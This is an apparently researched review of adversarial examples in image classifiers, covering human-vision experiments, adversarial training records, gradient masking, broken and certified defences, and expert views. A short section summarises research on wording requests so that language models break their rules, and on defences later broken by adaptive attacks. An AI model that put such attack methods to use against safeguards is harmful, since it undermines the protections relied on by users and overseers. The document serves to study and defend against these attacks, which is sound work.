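Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of jammed images onto images that both networks had classified correctly. The new image took on the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They conclude that the fine detail misleads a network only in combination with the rest of its own image. But the detail might also have too little influence to change the label of an image that the network recognises easily, even if it would change the label of a borderline one.

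Which images were jammed depended heavily on the network. When two networks had different designs, the images jammed for both usually made up less than 15% of those jammed for at least one. This fits Li's finding that fragile patterns depend on how a network learns as well as on the data.

### What would decide the dispute

Researchers on both sides now accept that the relabelling experiment works, that standard attacks often alter patterns that help classify normal photographs, and that some adversarial examples are accidents of a single network. They disagree on how much the data determine which fragile patterns networks learn, and on whether networks would still be vulnerable without those patterns.

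An experiment on computer-generated images could test the second point. Researchers would draw objects of known classes and add a faint texture to each image, which would match the class in one version of the dataset and be random in the other. They would train the same networks on both versions, attack them, and repeat the relabelling experiment.

If useful fragile patterns are the main cause, networks trained with random textures should be much harder to fool, and a new network should learn little from their adversarial examples. If the cause is the shape of the decision regions, the two groups should be about equally easy to fool. Nakkiran's black and white squares already provide a task without fragile patterns, but it is far simpler than recognising objects. In a richer task, it is hard to ensure that the designers haven't overlooked other fragile patterns in the drawings.

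## Whether human vision shows that a robust classifier is possible

People still see a pig in the photograph that a network labels "airliner". Researchers often take this as evidence that a robust image classifier can exist, since human vision seems to be one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, draw a parallel with object recognition itself, which researchers expected computers to manage because brains already did. In full, the argument goes as follows:

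1. Changes within the usual perturbation budgets do not alter what people see in a photograph.
2. People also classify unaltered photographs accurately.
3. Human vision is therefore a classifier that is both accurate and robust.
4. Theorems that rule out such a classifier must rest on assumptions that photographs do not meet.

Even if every step holds, the argument refutes only the first of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's four hypotheses, which is that no robust classifier exists. Researchers could still lack the examples or the training method to find one. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if people are vulnerable too, security research should perhaps concentrate on systems that stay secure even though parts of them are not robust.

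The first step is automatically true under the usual definition of an adversarial example, which covers only images that a person would still judge correctly. That definition can't be used to test people, so Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the original photograph. They assumed their changes were too small to alter the true class.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

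Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks at once to make each change, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. A filter in front of the networks blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The L∞ limit was 32/255, four times the usual limit and large enough for people to notice the change.

Thirty-eight people viewed images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flickering random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned some of the adversarial changes upside down before adding them, which kept their size and texture but meant they no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks not used to make the changes, the flipped versions altered fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the unflipped changes succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

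Most participants were less accurate with the real attack than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and reports an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

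An attack could cause errors by covering up important parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the attacker's class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the changes contained some information about that class. With unlimited time, though, people generally recognised the original object.

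### Images that stay on the screen

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, with L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph. In one experiment, both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other questions, more like a truck. Both copies plainly showed an omelette, so the visible content did not favour either one.

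In three experiments of this kind, each with about 390 people, participants tended to choose the same copy as the networks. On average, they chose it 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and this bias grew with the budget. At a budget of 2/255, people in the omelette experiment chose the copy intended by the attack 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If both the people and the network guessed whenever the change had no effect, the change decided about 4% of the people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

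The effect on perception is reliable, but it doesn't contradict the first step of the argument. When participants had to name a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The forced choice reveals a weak influence that the visible object normally outweighs.

Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak, depended on the choice of images and answer options, and fell to near chance when they controlled for such factors. Many of the images in this dispute looked like television static or collages, and guessing a machine's label for such an image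 is different from misjudging a photograph.

### Small changes that do alter what people see

Elsayed and colleagues altered their images with ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks and found a much larger effect. Each photograph they altered consisted of 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. They showed every image for 200 milliseconds, with no flickering pattern afterwards, and the 119 participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

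When the image changes had an L2 norm of at most 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size generated using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same limit, did not work either.

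An L2 change of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and random changes of that size leave people's answers intact. But it is large for research on attacks. Spread evenly, it moves each pixel value by about 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 12 on images of this size. People first chose the target category more than 10% of the time at an L2 budget of about 9, so the effect begins at sizes comparable to the usual benchmark, although an L2 attack can concentrate its change on fewer pixels than the 8/255 limit permits.

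Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes" between categories. It is less clear whether the changes fool people. Large attacks on robust networks tend to add visible parts of the target class to the picture, as Tsipras and colleagues had noticed. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption, so a longer look did not correct it. If people consistently see a dog in the altered picture, they may be right that it now shows one.

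### Why people have had an easier test

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so experiments on people rely on attacks made for other systems. Such attacks can miss nearly all of a classifier's weaknesses. For instance, a newly trained network would seem robust if it were tested only with Nakkiran's adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) came closer to attacking a brain directly. The researchers recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each day, they attacked a network that modelled these sites, showed the monkey the altered images, and retrained the network on the recorded responses. Between the second and the sixth day, the effect of changes with an L2 size of 1 grew by a factor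 of 2.7. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, moves each pixel value by less than one level out of 255.

The sites in the monkey's brain were about ten times less sensitive than units near the end of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The brain's measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better model would find stronger attacks. The monkey might still have judged the pictures correctly, because recognising an object depends on many neurons together, and their combined response can stay the same even when each neuron's response changes.

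Attacks made with a robust network would test people thoroughly only if the network closely resembled human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found large differences. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

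The four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while a majority vote of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks had to average 50%, because every answer agreed with exactly one of the two networks being compared. The informative result is that none of the four did better than the rest. A network that saw these pictures as people do would have scored about 86%. The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, whereas people matched each other's 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did no better than the less robust ones.

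Brain recordings support the same conclusion. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to the macaque's visual areas than ordinary networks were, although the nine strongly resembled each other. The networks used to steer Gaziv's participants are therefore useful but imperfect guides to human vision, and people may have weaknesses that no current network would reveal. Some may even be unique to one person. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step towards finding these by fitting models to individuals and using them to choose ambiguous images that different people see differently.

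People also move their eyes around a picture, and later stages of their visual system send signals back to earlier ones, while the networks in these experiments process a fixed image in a single pass. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people with unlimited time resist their attacks. The feedback connections may make human vision more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable as the networks, but to attacks that single-pass networks cannot produce.

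The budget also gives people an advantage over any classifier that relies on patterns other than those people use, because researchers chose it to contain changes that people hardly notice. Some of these changes are still visible. A survey described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses a change of 8/255 to show participants what a highly altered image looks like.

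### When the right answer changes

Suppose an edit small enough to fall within the budget of the standard robustness test makes people see a handwritten 3 as a 5. A network that still answers "3" is wrong, but it passes the test because the test keeps the original label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance-based adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained to resist small changes are more prone to this error than ordinary ones.

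Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits. For each digit, a program searched for the closest example of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to edit the original. The researchers also made some edits by hand. They counted an edit as successful if more than 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new class:

| L∞ budget (scale from 0 to 1) | Automatic edits that changed the class | Edits by hand that changed the class |
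|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of the test digits under any change within a budget of 0.4. Its answers matched people's on 60% of the digits edited automatically and 12% of those edited by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the network's answer.

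Choosing a smaller budget does not remove the conflict. The smallest edit that changes an image's class varies in size from image to image. If the budget is larger than this edit, a perfectly robust network must get the edited image wrong. If the budget is smaller, the network may still fail on harmless changes slightly larger than the budget. A measure of distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could label each image by its nearest example.

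Photographs have the same problem. In one of their illustrations, an L2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. If both groups measured distance on the same scale, Gaziv's budget of 30 is large enough to replace the whole object, and even a flawless observer would then have to change their answer.

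At the usual budgets, the conflict probably affects far fewer photographs, mainly those that are already ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a cat that looks a little like a dog. A change of 8/255 makes it look more like one, even to someone with unlimited time to study it. Perfect robust accuracy may therefore be the wrong target. It would be fairer to have people relabel the altered images and measure how often the network agrees with them.

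### What the explanations predict about people

If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people ignore, attacks on them should barely affect people. Attacks on robust networks have to change robust features, so they should affect people strongly. Gaziv's results fit both predictions. The slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured could mean that people use non-robust features a little. It could also come from the small changes that an attack makes to robust features, which Goh found in the relabelling experiment. Researchers could separate these explanations by designing attacks that leave a robust network's features unchanged and checking whether the bias remains.

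The accounts based on decision regions predict that people's categories stay coherent far from ordinary photographs, where training does little to constrain a network. The pictures in Reznik's experiment were often strange, yet people agreed about them much more than robust networks did. Adversarial training covers only images close to natural ones, so it does not train the network to agree with people elsewhere. Reznik's result supports the general idea, but nobody has sampled a person's "cat" region to test whether it has as few dimensions as Salvatore and colleagues suppose.

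The closest evidence for superposition is the sensitivity of the macaque's neurons. Neurons that help represent many features should respond to small, well-chosen changes in an image, as Guo's recording sites did. But neurons that respond to fragile patterns in the image would do the same, so sensitivity alone does not show whether features overlap.

Some theorems show that almost every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, and they apply to any classifier that meets their assumptions, including a brain. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that people should have adversarial examples because they sometimes misclassify natural or noisy images. People's adversarial examples need not be the ones that fool networks, so people's resistance to attacks designed for networks does not refute the claim. The argument from human vision is therefore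 weakest against the theorems it was supposed to exclude, although those theorems depend on assumptions about the data that photographs may not satisfy.

If robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn, people should have some advantage in learning them. Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible advantages: people learn from richer experience than collections of still photographs, use their vision for many tasks, represent objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections in the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite studies in which networks became more robust when researchers gave them similar advantages.

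Brain data can also directly improve a network's robustness. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes networks that learn to classify images while matching activity from a person's visual system. The networks became more robust as they were matched to regions further along the visual pathway. Human vision therefore seems to contain information about robust recognition that class labels alone do not supply, but these experiments do not show which of the brain's advantages provides that information.

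## Whether stronger training and larger models remove the vulnerability

Researchers can make networks more robust without knowing why they are vulnerable. Since 2017, researchers have trained larger networks on more images, and the best CIFAR-10 networks now classify about three-quarters of test images correctly under attack. If the same methods could close the remaining gap, the vulnerability would be mainly a matter of resources.

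### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The researchers who run RobustBench test each network with AutoAttack and record a lower figure if a stronger attack succeeds. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, these entries mark the main steps:

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
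| 2019 | With extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | With extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | With 50 million computer-generated images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | With 300 million computer-generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 figure is close to Mądry and colleagues' own measurement of 45.8%, so years of better attacks have barely reduced it. Robust accuracy rose by 15 points in the first two years and by 14 points in the next five. In April 2026, the 2024 network still topped the list.

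*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher result, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. Much of the gain came from longer training, as the same design reached 72.17% robust accuracy after a fifth as many passes through the data. The researchers measured these accuracies themselves, and the network was not on the April 2026 leaderboard.

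For ImageNet, the standard L∞ budget is only 4/255. The four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues compared with people show how accuracy varies with size:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

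The larger networks are more robust, but the ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, so size is not the only difference. Each robust accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.5 points because it was measured on a sample of 1,000 images.

Robust networks are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 (L∞), 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. Only two of the 186 were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one. For CIFAR-100, using only exact matches reduced the gap to 14 points.

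Some researchers recover part of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Two such combinations on RobustBench have clean accuracies of about 95.2%, but their robust accuracies are 69.7% and 68.1%, below those of the best single networks.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 list. They also estimated how much further the same approach could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and varied how closely those images resembled real ones. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With perfectly realistic training images, it reduces to

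L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

According to the fit, extra computing power is best spent enlarging the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computing power, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images but with the same computing power as the previous record holder, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder, which had 267 million parameters.

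The team's largest run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and produced the 73.71% network. At 10²⁵ operations, the fitted loss is 0.53, so further scaling could remove only about 0.05 before the loss reached E, which is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the losses into accuracies and estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

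This projection extends the fitted curve by eight or nine orders of magnitude, so a small error in the exponents would change the estimate enormously. It also assumes the current method of adversarial training, and a more efficient method would have a different curve. The estimate is therefore better evidence that today's method is inadequate than that the problem is intractable.

### How people did on the same images

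To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three of the researchers classified each image and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also classified the images.

The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If the people had correctly classified every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, which the researchers note matches the projected limit for networks.

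An image counted as valid if two of the four classifiers, or one person with high confidence, chose the original label. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In these images, the attack had added what looked like a different animal or vehicle. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

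Invalid images therefore explain only part of the network's failures. People could still identify the original class of the other 1,902 images, or 19% of the test set.

The human figure of about 90% is also uncertain. It comes from only three people, all from the research team, who saw attacks designed against a network rather than against them. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people can see, so attacks on an even more robust network could make more images invalid and shift the limit. The match between the two limits could then be partly a coincidence.

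### How a defence can hide the gradient

Most other defences claimed much larger gains for less computing power and then failed. The usual reason is gradient masking, in which a defence prevents an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing them. For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 32 levels before passing the image to an ordinary network:

1. The attack asks how the loss would change if a pixel value changed very slightly.
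2. A very slight change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero.
3. Projected gradient descent finds no direction that raises the loss, and the image stays at its starting point.
4. The network classifies the image correctly, and the researchers count it as robust.

But a budget of 8/255 is nearly the distance between two rounding levels, so the attacker can move almost any value to the next level. The attacker finds out which way to move it by keeping the rounding when computing the network's output and ignoring it when computing the gradient. The rounded image is so similar to the original that this approximate gradient is still accurate enough to use.

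Randomness can also hide the gradient. If a defence randomly shifts or blurs the image each time the network runs, a single gradient may be misleading, but an attacker can average the gradients over many random draws.

Even an unusually confident network can have this effect. If the score for the correct class exceeds all the others by 200, the probability of each other class is at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. Computers usually store such a small number as zero, which makes the gradient zero too. Dividing all the scores by 100 before computing the loss restores the gradient without changing which class has the highest score.

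### Thirteen defences, and later ones

In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry tested 13 defences that other researchers had proposed at leading machine learning conferences since 2018. Carlini reports in his slides *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* that they broke all 13, reducing accuracy under attack to roughly 0%. They needed only existing attack techniques, and one reviewer criticised their paper for this.

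Several of the original teams had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence can still fail if it follows a misleading gradient. The four researchers had to work out why each attack failed and choose a loss or an approximation that avoided the problem.

The same mistakes continued to appear. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Its reported accuracy on MNIST was more than 60% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10%. The defence also seemed more accurate under attack (94%) than on unmodified images (83%), which can only mean that the attack was too weak.

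Carlini reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code. The code had used an approximation for the gradient of one step, although the real gradient worked better. The designers then added a rounding step, and Carlini broke the new version by changing one line to add the approximation that rounding requires. A third version also failed after a one-line change.

Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples if a defence hides the gradient. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that researchers can add to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal features. AutoAttack gave record results, but stronger attacks removed the gains on CIFAR-10 and, as RobustBench records, on CIFAR-100. An earlier addition, based on differential equations, had the same problem:

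| Addition to a robust network | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, 2024 network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, 2023 network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equations, 2021 network, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

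In every row, the network with the addition was slightly less robust than the one without it. This casts doubt on MeanSparse's claimed ImageNet record of 62.12%, up from 59.56%, because that figure also comes from AutoAttack.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* proposed a defence inspired by biological vision. The network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It makes predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last one, and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any single prediction. This was meant to force an attacker to fool many partly independent classifiers at once.

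Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100, above the record. They did this without adversarial training and with a fraction of the computation. Attacks on their network also produced images that resembled the target class, which researchers had come to associate with real robustness.

Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the random changes to the image and the rule for combining predictions both hid the gradient. Standard adaptive attacks then reduced robust accuracy on both datasets to a small fraction of the original figures. The result also weakens the common rule of thumb that a network is hard to fool if its gradients look meaningful to people.

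### Robustness with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the network's answer, so a better attack can't overturn the result. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% for changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its accuracy on unaltered images is 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary network.

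Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks. Carlini's slides credit it to work by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, and list it with adversarial training as an approach that had survived. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and outputs the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this label cannot change within an L2 distance of

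R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 3 levels out of 255.

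The guarantee works because noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r shifts all the copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, all the copies labelled "dog" lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. The share of copies labelled "cat" then falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), and this share stays above one half until r reaches 0.64.

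The guarantee is hard to extend to larger changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. To guarantee the label against a change that large with noise of σ = 0.5, the network would have to label 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. More noise increases the radius for the same probability but also hides the object. Researchers also have to estimate the probability from a sample. If they test 100,000 copies and all get the same label, they can be 99.9% confident only that the label's probability is above 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

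Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so early versions of the method required special training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. However, that budget is tiny for images of this size. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale.

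More data also helps here. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the estimated performance of randomized smoothing scales well with the amount of data. It also covers 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. Training these networks longer on a fixed dataset brought diminishing gains, as did adding data without making the networks larger.

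### Language models

Attackers can also word a request to make a language model break its rules. Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation budget for text, so the results are not directly comparable with those for images.

Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example in training, but attackers still gained more from extra computing power than defenders did.

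Longer reasoning has helped in some cases. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models more computing power for each answer. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, with important exceptions, even though the models had received no adversarial training for these tasks. But the result covers only the attacks that the researchers tried, and defences for language models, like those for images, have often failed against later attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The designers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

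### What the record implies for the explanations

We learn little from the broken defences about why networks are vulnerable, because most of them hid the gradient and left the underlying classifier nearly as easy to fool as before. The progress in adversarial training is more informative and best supports the view that robust classifiers exist but take more data to learn. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only the real CIFAR-10 images, it had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

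Unlike new photographs, however, generated images add little new information about what cats or trucks look like, because the generators learned largely from CIFAR-10. Part of their benefit may come from preventing the network from memorising its training images. Memorisation is a different obstacle from the shortage of information that Schmidt and colleagues' theorem describes.

Clean accuracy rose from 87% to 94% while robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74%. This needs explaining under the non-robust-feature view, because clean accuracy might have been expected to fall if robustness always required giving up useful patterns. Both can rise if the extra images help a network learn robust features that partly replace the fragile ones. The gap that Bunzel measured suggests that the replacement is incomplete, but many of the robust networks had extra training images and their ordinary counterparts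 often did not. Training both kinds of network on the same 300 million images would give a better estimate of how much the fragile patterns add to clean accuracy.

Bubeck and Sellke's parameter-count law and the superposition explanation both imply that larger networks should be more robust. Size does help during adversarial training, but a 79-million-parameter network beat one more than three times its size, so parameter count was not the main limit there. Ordinary training still produces large networks with zero robust accuracy. This doesn't rule out superposition, since a larger network may use its extra dimensions to store more features instead of separating the ones it has.

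Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. This guarantees that the prediction won't change within a certain radius of the image, but the radius is small, and adding enough noise to enlarge it lowers accuracy. If adversarial examples occupied only tiny pockets around each photograph, the vote would remove them with little loss of accuracy. Many of the misclassified regions must therefore be too broad to average away. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' finding that isolated bugs account for many of the smallest successful attacks on ordinary networks but almost none at 8/255.

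The projected requirement of 10³⁰ operations resembles what we would expect if no efficient algorithm could find a robust classifier, but the projection covers only one training method on one dataset. The 1,902 valid images that the best network got wrong are stronger evidence against the hypothesis that no robust classifier exists. People could still recognise the objects in them, so the attack had not removed the information needed for a correct answer.

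## How hard experts judge the problem to be, and why

Most researchers who have commented publicly on adversarial examples describe the problem as hard and progress as slow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call resistance to small, norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved, and say the field has struggled even to understand fully why the vulnerability exists. They also warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress, but this warning is mainly about the field's move to language models, not a forecast for image classifiers.

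Nicholas Carlini, who wrote that paper with three other researchers, has been saying similar things for years. He wrote "Defenses are really hard" in his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. In a podcast interview from about early 2025, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he predicted that models would probably remain about as vulnerable as they were. He had some hope that new ideas would make them robust within a couple of years, but he was not optimistic.

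Carlini uses the non-robust-feature account as a working explanation of adversarial examples. He said in the interview that it may be incorrect but points him in the right direction more often than not. He thinks it may also explain why compressing a network does not make it more robust, although some researchers once expected it would. On this account, the compressed network still needs the same features.

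Adi Shamir, who won the Turing Award for his work in cryptography, was more confident about the cause. In a September 2023 lecture, *The Insecurity of Deep Neural Networks*, he said that adversarial examples were still a mystery "in spite of tremendous effort". He showed how Ian Goodfellow and Dan Boneh had explained them differently, and quoted Carlini as saying publicly that he did not know what they were. Shamir then presented his dimpled manifold model as the solution. He was less hopeful about a remedy. *Can You Tell Cats Apart from Guacamole?*, a Heidelberg Laureate Forum blog post about the lecture, reports him as saying that there was no effective way to recognise adversarial examples, and adds that nobody could yet overcome the problem.

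Stanislav Fort treats the problem as a small version of AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), he argues that people recognise objects without being able to write down how, so they have to teach machines through examples. Human values pose the same difficulty. In both cases, the machine can match people closely on average and still fail badly where an attacker looks for failures. Fort thinks the vision problem is probably much easier than alignment because it is more constrained and has established benchmarks. He expected researchers to make progress fairly quickly, although others broke his proposed defence later that year.

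These statements represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to, because several come from Carlini. In the interview, he said his papers had probably broken more defences of image classifiers than everyone else's combined. He knows the failures better than almost anyone, but he has also spent much of his career looking for them. Shamir and Fort were each presenting their own solution. Aleksander Mądry, whose group proposed the non-robust-feature account, was milder. He wrote in *Robust ML*, an undated set of slides, that machine learning is impressive but "still a bit far from robust". There appears to be no survey asking a broad sample of researchers how hard the problem is, so nobody knows how widely the field shares these views.

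### The Turing Award as a yardstick

The description of the problem as "Turing-award-level" has no known author and is best treated as an informal yardstick. The Association for Computing Machinery gives the Turing Award for technical contributions of major and lasting importance to computing, whether or not they were difficult.

Winning a Turing Award is only loosely related to how long the work took. Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman shared the 2002 award for the RSA algorithm, which made public-key cryptography practical. They found it within about a year of the paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman that introduced the idea. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for decades of work that made deep neural networks central to computing.

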